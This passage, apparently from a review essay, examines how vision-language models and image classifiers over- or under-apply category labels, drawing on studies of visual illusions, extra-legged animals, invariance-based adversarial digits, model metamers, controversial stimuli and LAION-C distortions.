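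Claude 3.5's errors are harder to explain by recall, because it did nearly as badly on controls without the illusion pattern, which showed only, say, two unequal circles. Shinozaki and colleagues suggest that it may be poor at recognising abstract figures, or that models tend to answer "same". But its other answers imply that it detected the differences. When asked how the figures *appeared*, it was right on all 17 controls, and recall could hardly have supplied those answers with no illusion pattern in the picture. When asked how the figures actually were, it got 15 of the 17 wrong.

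The wording may be partly responsible. The instructions told the model to judge the actual features regardless of how the figure appeared, which suggests that the two differ. People read the same instructions and weren't misled. If the wording did mislead Claude 3.5, the model took the question itself as a sign that there was an illusion, rather than misperceiving the circles or mistaking them for a familiar picture.

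### Fifteen models and a real difference

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, built a larger test called VI-Probe. It covers 27 illusions. In a typical original, two targets are equal, and in the changed versions they really differ, at ten strengths. Each picture also has a plain counterpart without the illusion pattern. The researchers asked 15 models both whether the targets were the same and whether they were different, and counted a picture as correct only if both answers were right. Four of the models show the range of results:

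| | Original illusion | Changed illusion | Plain original | Plain changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 65.2% | 17.8% | 91.7% | 23.8% |

GPT-5 was almost always right about the classic illusions but almost always wrong about altered versions in which the targets really differed. A bias towards answering "yes" can't explain this, because GPT-5 gave opposite answers to opposite questions 92% of the time across the whole test.

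Haiku's results look much better, and Sun and colleagues take them as a sign that it relies on what it sees, but judging by their average scores, neither Haiku nor GPT-5 could tell a changed illusion from an unchanged one. Both average 48.1% over the original and changed illusions. A model that never looked at the picture would average 50% if it answered the two opposite questions consistently, whether it always said "same" or tossed a coin. GPT-5 nearly always answered "same", while Haiku said "same" about as often as "different". Inconsistent answers count as errors, so the models could have some real ability to tell the versions apart, but probably not much.

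GPT-5 failed on 95.5% of the changed illusions, but it also failed on 47.8% of the changed plain figures, which had no famous pattern to recognise. About half of its failures on the illusions would therefore probably have happened without the famous pattern. Qwen2.5-VL 72B failed on 82.2% of the changed illusions and 76.2% of the changed plain figures, so the pattern made little difference. Sun and colleagues likewise conclude that the models fail for different reasons, GPT-5 mainly because memory overrides visual input and the Qwen models mainly because their visual perception is poor.

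Even GPT-5's extra failures may not all come from memory. A ring of large circles around a target could make its size harder to judge for a model that had never been trained on the Ebbinghaus illusion. The experimenters could separate the two explanations by surrounding the targets with an equally busy pattern that doesn't come from a well-known illusion.

Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy on changed pictures rose by 64 points, which they take as evidence that it can see the differences when it isn't relying on memory. But its accuracy on the originals fell by 84 points, so the instruction seems to have switched its usual answer from "same" to "different" without making it look more closely.

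The researchers had people judge some of the VI-Probe pictures to find how strong a change had to be for them to notice it about 95% of the time. Most models still failed on the illusions at that strength. The results for individual strengths are hard to interpret, though, because GPT-5's accuracy on plain figures reportedly fell from 70% to 25% as the change got stronger, when a larger difference should be easier to see.

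### Newer models and edited pictures

Two recent models did much better on plain figures. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without thinking, on 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. Some of the plain drawings contained a real difference of 10%, such as one line being longer than the other. On these, Haiku without thinking picked the correct side 77% of the time, and the other three combinations of model and setting did so 99% or 100% of the time.

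Watanabe asked about each picture in eight ways, ranging from a false statement about the figure to a true one, which he calls an instruction ladder. When asked which line is *actually* longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. When the question was which line *looks* longer, illusory answers made up 71% to 89% of the total even after the prompt had stated the truth. These answers may not be errors, since people also continue to see an illusion after measuring the lines.

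The clearest errors involved pictures altered so that they no longer produce an illusion. In the Kanizsa triangle, three discs with missing wedges make people see a triangle that nobody drew. The triangle disappears if the wedges face outwards, but the models still reported one in 90% to 100% of their answers. They also said that two patterns of the kind that seem to move were moving or shimmering, even though Watanabe had removed the feature that causes the effect. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' thinking named the illusion and its usual answer before the models gave their own, which is about the most direct evidence of recall available without looking inside a model. The models extended the illusion's label to figures that only looked like it.

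Recall of a fixed answer doesn't explain everything, however. Watanabe also drew versions in which the pattern favours the opposite side, for instance by swapping the arrowheads of the two lines. A model that always picks the top line would then name the illusory side half the time. Sonnet with thinking named it in 85% of the answers that picked a side, even after the prompt had given the true answer, so it was responding to the arrowheads. As Watanabe points out, it may have learned how people describe such figures, or it may process them in a way that produces a similar effect, and his data don't show which.

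He tested no human participants and relied on published research for what people see. He also put the real 10% differences only into pictures without the illusion pattern, so these two models have still not been tested on Ullman's unequal lines with arrowheads, which combine a real difference with a familiar pattern.

In *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe their entry to a 2026 competition, which averaged 90.5% over changed and unchanged illusions by editing the pictures before passing them to Claude Opus 4.6. To compare two circles, their software removed the surroundings, mirrored one half of the picture and laid it over the other, so a visible ring meant the circles differed in size. They then took a vote over five of the model's answers for each picture.

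Editing can clearly make the answer available to a model, but the score doesn't show how well Opus 4.6 would judge the original pictures unaided. The researchers had prepared edits for each type of illusion in advance, most of them suggested by three VLMs that analysed how the illusions work, and the software chose among them using keywords in the question. The model then only had to look for a ring, which is a different and easier task than comparing two circles. Some prompts also changed how strict the model was. The one for line lengths told it to answer "not equal" only if the difference was truly dramatic.

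### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

Counting is the clearest test of the other error, because everyone can agree on the right answer. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used an image generator to add an extra leg to 91 well-known animals, making 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini how many legs each animal had. They also made similar changes to logos, flags and game boards, and drew grids in which one cell breaks the pattern of its neighbours.

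| What the researchers changed | Correct count | Usual count |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, one extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| National flags, one star or stripe | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Pieces on a chess or xiangqi board | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Rows or columns of a game board | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| One cell in a patterned grid | 22.4% | 43.5% |

These are averages over the five models. In the last row, the "usual" count is what you would expect from the surrounding cells. On a sample of unaltered pictures, all five models named the subject and gave the right count every time, so they could understand the questions.

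GPT-5, which the researchers tested later, got 84.7% of the chess questions right but only 4.8% of the animal questions. Grok-4 got 2.6% of the animal questions right. Both models came out in 2025, so these figures may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

Vo and colleagues showed 78 volunteers ten animal pictures each, half of them altered, for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. Volunteers who had two seconds counted the altered animals' legs correctly 93.8% of the time, and those who had 0.2 seconds did so 50% of the time. The comparison with models slightly favours people, who chose from a list of answers and would have realised after a few pictures that extra legs were common. The models had to answer each question without any hint that the picture might be altered. These differences seem very unlikely to explain a gap of more than 90 points. There are no human results for logos, flags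 or boards.

In most of these questions, the label isn't in dispute. A model that calls a five-legged puma a puma is right. The shoes are an exception, because Vo and colleagues also asked whether the logo on a shoe with four stripes was an Adidas logo, which has three. In their published example, all five models said yes, which the researchers count as wrong. This question is about where a label stops, and its answer is less obvious than the number of stripes. Some people might call the logo a fake, and others might call it the Adidas logo with a stripe added. Nobody asked them, so we can't say whether the models applied the label more widely than people do.

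### Did the models see the extra leg?

When nearly all the wrong answers are the usual number, the natural explanation is that the model recalled it. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Vo and colleagues kept the pictures the same but replaced neutral descriptions in the question with the subject's name, changing "this puzzle" to "this Sudoku puzzle", for example. On the chess and xiangqi pieces, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 44% to 16%, so the name must have made the model more likely to give the usual number.

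But recall can't be the whole story, because several tests made the models less reliant on the usual answer without making them much more accurate. In one, o4-mini first saw a normal animal and a five-legged one, both labelled with the number of legs, and then got a hint that the next animal had an unusual number:

| o4-mini on altered animals | Usual count | Correct count | Some other number |
|---|---|---|---|
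| No help | 97.3% | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Examples and hint | 13.0% | 8.3% | 78.7% |

The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two. With the hint, o4-mini mostly stopped giving the usual number and gave another wrong one instead. If memory had been overriding a correct count, the hint not to rely on memory should have led the model to give that count.

GPT-4.1 reached 61% with the same help, but we can't be sure it counted the legs. Three quarters of the test animals were mammals with five legs, and the prompt included an example with five legs, so a model could do well by repeating "five".

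Removing the background from the pictures gave a similar result on a larger scale. Across all the tasks, usual answers fell by 41 points but correct ones rose by only 21, so other errors replaced about half of the lost usual answers. The researchers had invented the patterns in the grids, so the models could not have remembered them, yet more than half of the wrong answers there still matched the neighbouring cells. Models seem to fill in the answer that fits a pattern, whether the pattern comes from training or from the image itself.

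Vo and colleagues tested whether the extra leg was missing from the output of the vision encoder in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts one fact from a model's internal numbers, on that output. The probe could tell four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time. The complete model was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, because it called nearly everything four-legged.

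This suggests that the information was there and the model didn't use it, but two things weaken the argument. First, the probe learned from more than 5,000 labelled pictures, and an image generator had edited every five-legged animal, so the probe may have learned to spot traces of the editing rather than count legs. Second, on plain pictures of four or five rectangles, the probe was right 99% of the time and the model only 66%. Rectangles have no usual number for the model to recall, so this model is bad at turning what its encoder captures into a count even without a remembered answer to mislead it.

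Letting a model crop and zoom improved its accuracy only slightly. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini the largest versions of the pictures in a chat interface with these tools, and it used them for 72 of the 182 animal questions (about 40%). Its accuracy on the animals rose from 0% to 3.3%, or 6 correct answers. All 6 were on questions where it used a tool, but it answered the other 66 of those questions incorrectly.

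Pointing worked far better. Moondream-2B, a very small model, has a counting function that marks the position of every leg and then counts the marks. It got 74% of the altered animals right. Molmo-72B can answer with or without pointing, and it was right 90% of the time when it pointed, against 49% overall. Asking the original five models to locate each leg before counting raised their accuracy only from 2.1% to 2.8%. Pointing also didn't work on every kind of image, since Moondream got 2% on the game boards and none of the grid cells.

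These results fit a model that registers the animal as a whole, without separating its legs, and then gives the usual number for that animal. The model relies on memory because it lacks a proper count, and memory determines which wrong number it gives. A model that marks each leg has a count and doesn't need to rely on the usual number.

### Why a changed part can lower a rating and not a count

This may also explain an apparent conflict with NVRD. Models there lowered their ratings as soon as a new object gained or lost a part, such as a limb on a coral dome, yet they miss an extra leg on a dog.

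The two tasks have different requirements, however. To lower a rating from 7 to 6, a model only has to register that the second picture looks slightly less like the first, without identifying what has changed. To answer "five", it has to pick out each leg and keep count. A fifth leg might reduce the resemblance by a few per cent, which is enough to shift a rating a little but doesn't indicate how many legs there are.

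The drop in NVRD was also small. An average of about 6 after the first step could mean that the models noticed the change in half the pictures, rating those 5, and missed it in the other half, rating those 7. NVRD's added parts were large limbs, while some of the extra legs belonged to birds.

In another test, closer to NVRD's layout, Vo and colleagues showed the normal and altered animals side by side and asked whether they had the same number of legs. The five models correctly answered no for only 12% of the pairs. Showing the original didn't help, although a yes-or-no answer can't reveal slight uncertainty.

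A dog also has a usual number of legs, which a coral dome lacks, so the model can answer from memory only for the dog. In NVRD, this made little difference to the ratings, which had fallen about as far for known objects as for novel ones by the last level. We would expect this if ratings depend on overall resemblance and only counts depend on memory. But the two studies used different models and pictures, so this explanation is still a guess.

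An experimenter could test whether a model's errors come from recall or from judging by resemblance by combining a naming task with a counting task. The model would learn "blomwich" for a normal dog, rate whether a five-legged version could have the same name, and then count the legs. It would do the same with a coral dome that had gained a leg. If it miscounted only the dog's legs, recall would be the main problem. If it miscounted both while lowering both ratings, it would be responding to resemblance without keeping track of the parts. People should do the test too, because a high rating for the dog needn't be a mistake. Most people who can see all five legs would probably still call it a dog.

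## Images synthesised to separate a model's category from the human one

The researchers who drew five-legged dogs had to guess what a model would overlook. A search algorithm can find such weaknesses without that guess, by looking for an image that people and the model label differently. It repeatedly changes an image slightly, measures the effect and keeps the changes that bring it closer to this goal.

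The studies that work this way use image classifiers, not VLMs. A classifier divides a probability of 1 among a fixed list of labels, such as the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, and outputs the most probable one. It receives no question, so wording can't bias it towards yes. But it also can't answer "none of these", so it gives even random noise one of its labels. A VLM can reject a name, so the percentages for classifiers don't apply to VLMs.

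### Two ways to disagree

The formal account comes from Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. Suppose that a classifier gives an image x the label D(x) and that people give it the label o(x). We start from an image on which the two agree and change it into a new image x*. The classifier and people can then come apart in two ways:

perturbation-based example: D(x*) ≠ D(x), but o(x*) = o(x)

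invariance-based example: D(x*) = D(x), but o(x*) ≠ o(x)

In a perturbation-based example, the model's label changes but the human one doesn't. In the well-known case, faint noise makes a classifier switch from "cat" to "toaster", which is undergeneralisation of "cat". In an invariance-based example, the reverse happens. If someone edits the cat until people see a toaster and the classifier still answers "cat", it has overgeneralised "cat".

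The same image can be an example of both kinds, depending on the image it was made from. Suppose people read an image as a 5 and a classifier labels it 3. If it began as a 5, the model's label has changed, and if it began as a 3, the human label has. Jacobsen and colleagues call this a change of reference. So whenever a classifier that must pick one label disagrees with people, it extends one label too far (here, 3) and withdraws another too early (here, 5). In the "blomwich" case, by contrast, a model can accept the new word and still use "chair".

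Jacobsen and colleagues also showed how little of an image the label may depend on. They built a network that loses no information about its input, so they could run it backwards from its final numbers to an image. Only 1,000 of those numbers, one per ImageNet category, determine the label. They took these 1,000 from one photo and the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photo, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 categories. On normal photos, this network was about as accurate as two widely used ones. A similar attack on an ordinary network, ResNet-152, gave nearly the same result. The human label here is what a reader sees in the published pictures, which seems good enough when the whole subject has changed.

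The researchers attribute much of the problem to the usual training objective. It rewards a network for predicting the right label, and a few highly predictive features may be enough for that, so training doesn't push the network to use everything that matters to people.

### Digits edited until people read another digit

A vote is necessary when the edits are smaller. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) edited handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. The experiments are old and the images very simple, but the idea they tested still matters. Engineers had been training classifiers to be robust, meaning that they keep their label under any small change to the pixels. Tramèr and colleagues asked whether this training also made classifiers keep a label when they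 should drop it.

To turn an 8 into a 3, the researchers' program searched the training data for a digit of another class that overlapped closely with the 8 after a slight rotation, shift or resizing. It then divided the differences between the two images into patches and applied only some of them, to change as few pixels as possible. The successful edits changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. A second program could change every pixel, but by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Neither program used the classifiers that the researchers tested later.

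Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unedited. The researchers counted an edit as successful if at least 70% of the people who judged it agreed on a new digit. Answers were unanimous for 98 of the 100 unedited digits, so any disagreement about the edited digits came from the edits.

The table shows how often people read a new digit and, for those pictures only, how often classifiers did too:

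| Edit | People read a new digit | Ordinary classifier agrees | Five robust classifiers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels changed | 55% | 80% | 27% to 58% |
| Any pixel changed by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% to 19% |
| Any pixel changed by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8% to 27% |

One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. People read a different digit in 26% of these pictures when the limit was 0.3, and in 88% when it was 0.4.

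The 55% in the first row is probably too high for the 70% rule. Tramèr and colleagues report 55 pictures with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without a consensus, which adds up to 107, but there were only 100 pictures. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, gives 48, 34 and 18, which adds up to 100. The 55 may be the number of pictures for which a new digit was the most common answer, whether or not it met the 70% rule. The researchers used the most common answer when they picked pictures for testing the classifiers. The 2019 version has a similar mismatch for edits of up to 0.3, with 14 new labels by the 70% rule but 21% in its table.

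The ordinary classifier agreed with people more often than any robust one in all three rows. This comparison is less reliable than it looks, because in the 2019 version the ordinary classifier scored only 54% in the first row, below two of the robust ones, and 0% in the second.

A fairer comparison changes only the training. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of classifiers to resist increasingly large changes, and those that resisted larger changes agreed with people less often about the edited digits. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same with a different network and 100 of the handmade digits. The network's agreement with people fell from 80.0% to 57.9% after training to resist small changes. Each figure has a standard error of four or five points, so the 22-point drop is unlikely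 to be due to chance.

The 2020 study tested a classifier with a mathematical guarantee. Its developers had proved that for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could make it give a label other than the original digit's. On the 100 pictures that the program had edited within this limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time. People no longer saw the original digit in 37 of them, so the classifier agreed with people on 63%. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as 60%.) On the handmade pictures it agreed with people 12% of the time, while guessing among ten digits would give 10%. The proof is correct, but for those digits it guarantees the original label on every picture within the limit, including any that people read differently.

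### Why no single distance works

The trade-off can be drawn on a sheet of paper where every point is an image and images with similar pixels lie close together. A handwritten 3 is a dot in the middle, and a crooked line around it marks where people stop calling the image a 3. To the right, the line is only 2 cm from the dot, because a few well-placed pixels can turn the 3 into a 5. To the left, it is 10 cm away, because the 3 stays legible even after a lot of smudging.

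Robust training teaches the classifier to answer "3" everywhere within a circle around the dot. If the radius is 1 cm, the classifier may still stop answering "3" at a point 3 cm to the left, where people would still read a 3. A radius of 5 cm corrects that error, but the circle then also covers a strip 2 to 5 cm to the right, where people read a 5. The classifier is wrong in that strip because it has learned what it was trained to do. No radius avoids both errors, because the boundary of the human category isn't a circle.

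The human line would become a circle if we measured distance so that every image people call a 3 was closer to our 3 than any image they call something else. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With it, we could label any new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues gives the extreme case of a classifier that answers "3" to every image. It is perfectly robust, because no change to a 3 can alter its answer, but it also overgeneralises the label to images of everything else.

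Such errors can stay hidden in an ordinary test. All the classifiers in the table labelled 99% of unedited digits correctly. MNIST digits are centred, upright and clean, and few fall halfway between two digits, so a classifier can succeed by using features that people would consider irrelevant. One example from Tramèr and colleagues is the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and hardly changes under edits of up to 0.4.

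Rauter and colleagues tried to teach a network where people draw the boundary between digits. Ten people labelled 500 edited digits, and the researchers trained the network on these together with the usual small perturbations. It resisted 79.0% of the small perturbations and agreed with people on 71.0% of the handmade digits, compared with 88.9% and 57.9% for the network trained on small perturbations alone. Adding human labels near the boundary therefore recovered some of the lost agreement but made the network less robust. It still agreed with people less often than the network trained with neither the perturbations nor the edited digits.

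### Noise that a network labels as a dog

The edited digits all started close to a real digit. Another method starts from random noise to test how different an image can be from a photograph while a network still treats the two the same way.

The idea comes from human colour vision. Two lights can contain different wavelengths and still look identical, because they have the same effect on the eye, and psychologists call such pairs metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for artificial networks. They took a photo, say of a dog, and recorded the activations a, the numbers that the network computes at one of its stages. They then fed random noise to the network, recorded its activations a* at the same stage, and adjusted the pixels of the noise to reduce

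mismatch = ‖a* − a‖ / ‖a‖

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. Each stage works only with the output of earlier ones, so once the activations match at the chosen stage, they match at every later stage too. The network then labels the image "dog", just as it does the photo. The researchers used an image only if the match was far better than between unrelated photos and the network gave both images the same label.

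People saw each image briefly and chose one of 16 categories. Images matched to an early stage of a network still looked much like the photo. With images matched to late stages, recognition fell to near chance, about 6%, for the ten standard networks in the first two experiments. Many of these images look like coloured static. People's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern, so they weren't consistently seeing some other object.

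When the network applies "dog" to something that people can't recognise as a dog, it is overgeneralising by the plain definition, but the error differs from the one with the edited digits. Tramèr and colleagues counted a picture only if people read another digit in it, and left out pictures in which people could read nothing. Most metamers from late stages belong with the pictures left out. They resemble the fooling images that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune described in 2015, which contain nothing recognisable but still get a confident label. Classifiers learn to tell dogs from ships but not from static, so a "dog" label on static is weak evidence of where the network would separate a dog from a wolf. The human results from the 16-way task have a similar limit, since nobody could answer "nothing".

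Feather and colleagues tested several possible causes. Networks trained without category labels had the same problem. Networks trained on the repainted photos that Geirhos and colleagues had used to increase shape bias had it too, so a preference for texture doesn't explain it. People recognised the metamers of networks trained against small perturbations much more often, though never as often as ordinary photos.

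This last result is consistent with the digit experiments, where robust training made categories too wide, because the two tested different kinds of image. The edited digits stayed within the training's limit on changes to an image, where the classifier is forced to keep its label. The metamers began as noise, far outside that limit for any training image, where robust training imposes no rule but happens to have a good effect. The limits also differ in size. A limit of 0.4 is enough to turn one digit into another, whereas a common limit for photographs is 4/255, or about 0.016.

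Feather and colleagues then showed each network's metamers to the other networks. When people couldn't recognise an image, the other networks usually couldn't either. Each network therefore calls some images "dog" that people wouldn't, and these images are largely specific to that network.

If so, an image that matches several networks at once should look more like a dog. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, adjusting each image to match one network at a time and switching networks every ten steps, in rotation. With groups of three or four convolutional networks, the images remained recognisable even when the researchers matched late stages. The method didn't work with a group of four transformers, a newer type of network. With robust transformers, the images looked natural, but other networks often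 failed to recognise them.

The study had no human participants, though. It measured "recognisability" by how often about 25 other networks gave the expected label, and the remarks about what people can recognise come from the researchers' own viewing. Feather and colleagues had found that networks are a good substitute for people on average, but the natural-looking images from the robust transformers suggest that the substitution can fail. The result supports the idea that much of the excess is specific to each network, but it does not show that the categories several networks share are human ones.

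### One thousand images on which two classifiers disagree

Comparing boundaries between real categories requires images that look like objects. In 2020, Tal Golan and two colleagues tried using controversial stimuli, which are images that two models label differently. An algorithm searches for these images, and people's answers can support at most one of the two models. People tended to agree with the robust model's label when the other model was ordinary, but when both models were robust, people often couldn't recognise anything in the images.

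Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, with Golan among them, avoided this by searching only among the images that a generator can produce. BigGAN, a network trained on ImageNet photos, turns a list of numbers into a picture. The search adjusted 130 numbers, two of which set the mix of two categories, such as golden retriever and lion. If model 1 was supposed to see category A and model 2 category B, the search tried to minimise

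loss = −log P₁(A) − log P₂(B)

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two models assign. If both are 0.9, the loss is about 0.2. If model 1 is 99% sure of A but model 2 gives B only 1%, it is about 4.6, so the search can't succeed by convincing just one model.

The researchers used four robust classifiers, which form six pairs. Two are convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two are transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). With eight categories, including *indigo bird*, *tailed frog*, *container ship* and *military plane*, each pair of models can be assigned two different categories in 56 ways. Three images for each combination make 1,008 images in total (6 × 56 × 3).

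Sixty people then judged 168 images each, and every image received ten judgements. For each image, they saw the two categories that the models had chosen, without knowing where these came from. They picked one, with no time limit, and marked their answer as certain, hesitating or guessing. The researchers excluded four other participants for careless answers.

| Classifier | Agreement with people on the images made to target it |
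|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |

Other people's answers predicted a participant's answer far better. The majority answer among the other nine participants who saw the same image matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The four figures in the table had to average 50%, so that average is not evidence that each classifier did no better than chance. The two models always disagree about an image made for them, and people could choose only between the two models' answers, so every human answer matches exactly one model.

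Individual scores could still vary, and a model that drew its boundaries where people do would have won nearly all its contests. Reznik and colleagues simulated this by generating artificial human answers from each model's own preferences, with a realistic amount of disagreement. The favoured model scored 85.5% to 87.9%, leaving the other three with an average of about 38%. With real people, even the upper end of ResNet-101's confidence interval was only 55.3%, and people did not clearly prefer one model in any of the six pairs. None of the four models therefore came noticeably closer to people than the others.

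The images on which all ten participants agreed are the clearest cases. For each image, only one of the two models compared agreed with them, and each of the four models disagreed with them about half the time. If ten people choose "lion" and a model prefers "golden retriever", the model has extended "golden retriever" to an image that people, given this choice, call a lion. The models did no better when participants were certain, matching their answers 48.0% to 52.6% of the time. Because participants couldn't answer "neither", a certain answer means only that the image is clearly more like one category than the other.

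The models' confidence was slightly more informative. Reznik and colleagues also used a score from −1 to 1 that gives more weight to trials on which the person and the model were both sure. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.148 and ResNet-101 scored 0.102, which are weak results but better than chance. The two transformers' scores weren't reliably different from zero.

### Classifiers that took no part in the search

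A model that the search didn't target needn't agree with people 50% of the time on average. The four classifiers' agreement with people ranged from 64.6% to 72.0% when each was tested on images made for pairs of the other three. Reznik and colleagues tested another 17 robust classifiers on all 1,008 images, and these classifiers agreed with people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, with a mean of 67.3%. Two people who saw the same image agreed 81.3% of the time on average.

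The 81.3% agreement between individual people is a better standard than the figures of 85% and above, which compare a person with the majority, because a classifier might have resembled a normal person who disagrees with the majority. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so people were 31 points above chance in agreeing with one another, and the classifiers were 17 points above chance in agreeing with people. The classifiers had learned a good part of the human distinction, but not all of it.

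The 17 classifiers agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, no more than they agreed with people. They therefore don't all share a single category of lion that is larger than the human one. This matches what Feather and colleagues found with metamers. The published answers could be used to check whether the classifiers' errors are mostly individual, by taking their majority vote on each image. If they are, the vote should agree with people well above 67.3% of the time. Otherwise, the classifiers must share many errors.

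Classifiers' agreement with people didn't correlate significantly with their robustness, accuracy or size, although with 17 models a rank correlation would have to be nearly 0.5 to be significant even in a single test. All 21 classifiers were robust, so the experiment can't show whether robust training had moved their boundaries closer to people's or further away. The narrower claim is that robustness keeps a label stable close to ordinary photos but barely constrains where the classifier's boundary falls further away.

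### What chosen failures say about ordinary images

A search designed to find failures will find them at a higher rate than a user would. For each image, Reznik and colleagues' algorithm ran for up to 500 rounds of 22 candidates, or 11,000 in total. They ran it eight times for every combination of models and categories and kept the three most divisive results. The targeted models disagree with people about half of these images, but this rate does not measure how often they would disagree about photos from a phone. On ordinary ImageNet photos, the same four classifiers picked the right label out of 1,000 between 71.0% and 79.7% of the time.

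The 67.3% for the uninvolved classifiers is closer to a fair estimate, but the choice of images is still biased against them. The images were selected because robust classifiers disagreed on them, not because people did. If similar training makes the same images hard for robust classifiers, the uninvolved ones will score lower on this set than on ordinary images, while people won't. Adding images that people disagree on would make the test more even, and I would expect the 14-point gap to shrink.

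The failures weren't hard to find: the first round of searches supplied 991 of the 1,008 images, and the researchers repeated the search for only a few combinations. The search also succeeded for categories as different as a frog and a container ship, so the mismatch isn't confined to similar categories like a retriever and a lion. An accuracy test on ordinary photos would miss the mismatch between frog and ship, because such photos rarely fall between the two.

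So these images are good evidence of where a category boundary lies, but poor evidence of how often anyone will cross it. Estimating that frequency requires pictures that nobody selected for a model's mistakes, such as photos with ordinary blur or noise. NVRD is closer to this, since its changes follow fixed recipes instead of a search for what a model gets wrong.

Reznik and colleagues' search needs only a model's output probabilities, not access to its internal workings, so it could also run on some VLMs. Researchers could use it to find altered versions of a coral dome that one VLM accepts as a "blomwich" and another rejects, then ask people whether each one is a blomwich. Because people would be judging a single word, their answers would show directly whether the first model had applied it too broadly or the second too narrowly.

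## Distorted photographs that models recognise and people do not

People and models also disagree about photographs that nobody optimised to make them disagree, such as those mostly covered by stickers or heavy shadow. If the photo is of a dog, a model that answers "dog" is right even if people can't recognise the animal.

Whether such an answer counts as overgeneralisation depends on why people don't answer "dog". Only those who think the thing is no longer a dog reject the label. Those who can't tell what it is have no view on whether the label applies, and those who think they see a cat have made a mistake that the original photo would correct.

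### What a forced choice can't record

The main studies of distorted photographs make people choose from a fixed list of categories. Someone who can't tell what a picture shows has to guess, and someone who thinks it no longer shows a dog can't say so. That person might click "dog" as the nearest category, which counts as correct, or "cat", which counts as an error, but neither answer shows that they would no longer call the picture a dog.

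We can at least estimate the guessing. With 16 categories, if a share s of people recognise the object and the rest guess at random,

accuracy = s + (1 − s)/16

An accuracy of 30% then means that about 25% recognised the object. But the formula doesn't separate people who guessed from people who thought they saw a cat.

A rating scale has a similar problem, because a low rating can mean "this isn't one" or "I can't see one". An experimenter could separate these responses by adding the options "can't tell" and "none of these", then showing people the original photo. People who couldn't tell, or who saw a cat, would accept "dog" once they saw what was under the stickers, while those who had rejected the label would have no reason to change their minds.

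### Stickers, shapes and a checkerboard of light

Blurred and noisy photos are common on the web, so training sets of billions of web images contain many of them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six distortions for *LAION-C* that were unlikely to appear in such training sets, and applied each at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photos.

Nineteen students each classified 600 distorted photos. For each photo, they had 2.5 seconds to look and another two to click on one of 16 icons, such as dog, boat or tool. The researchers also tested 58 image classifiers and two VLMs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths of distortion. EVA, the best classifier overall, had learned partly by filling in hidden parts of pictures.

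| Distortion | What it does | Average person | Best person | GPT-4o | EVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photo of similar colour | 50.8 | 58.0 | 42.8 | 48.8 |
| Glitched | Shifts regions and colours sideways | 71.0 | 78.7 | 65.1 | 70.8 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the photo in short coloured lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker | 53.1 | 63.4 | 80.1 | 97.2 |
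| Geometric shapes | Scatters up to 1,000 shapes over the photo | 34.3 | 40.4 | 54.2 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | Scatters up to 1,200 scraps of other photos over it | 29.1 | 35.7 | 36.5 | 53.4 |
| All six | | 47.0 | 55.2 | 54.1 | 67.5 |

Each student apparently saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" in the last row combines several people.

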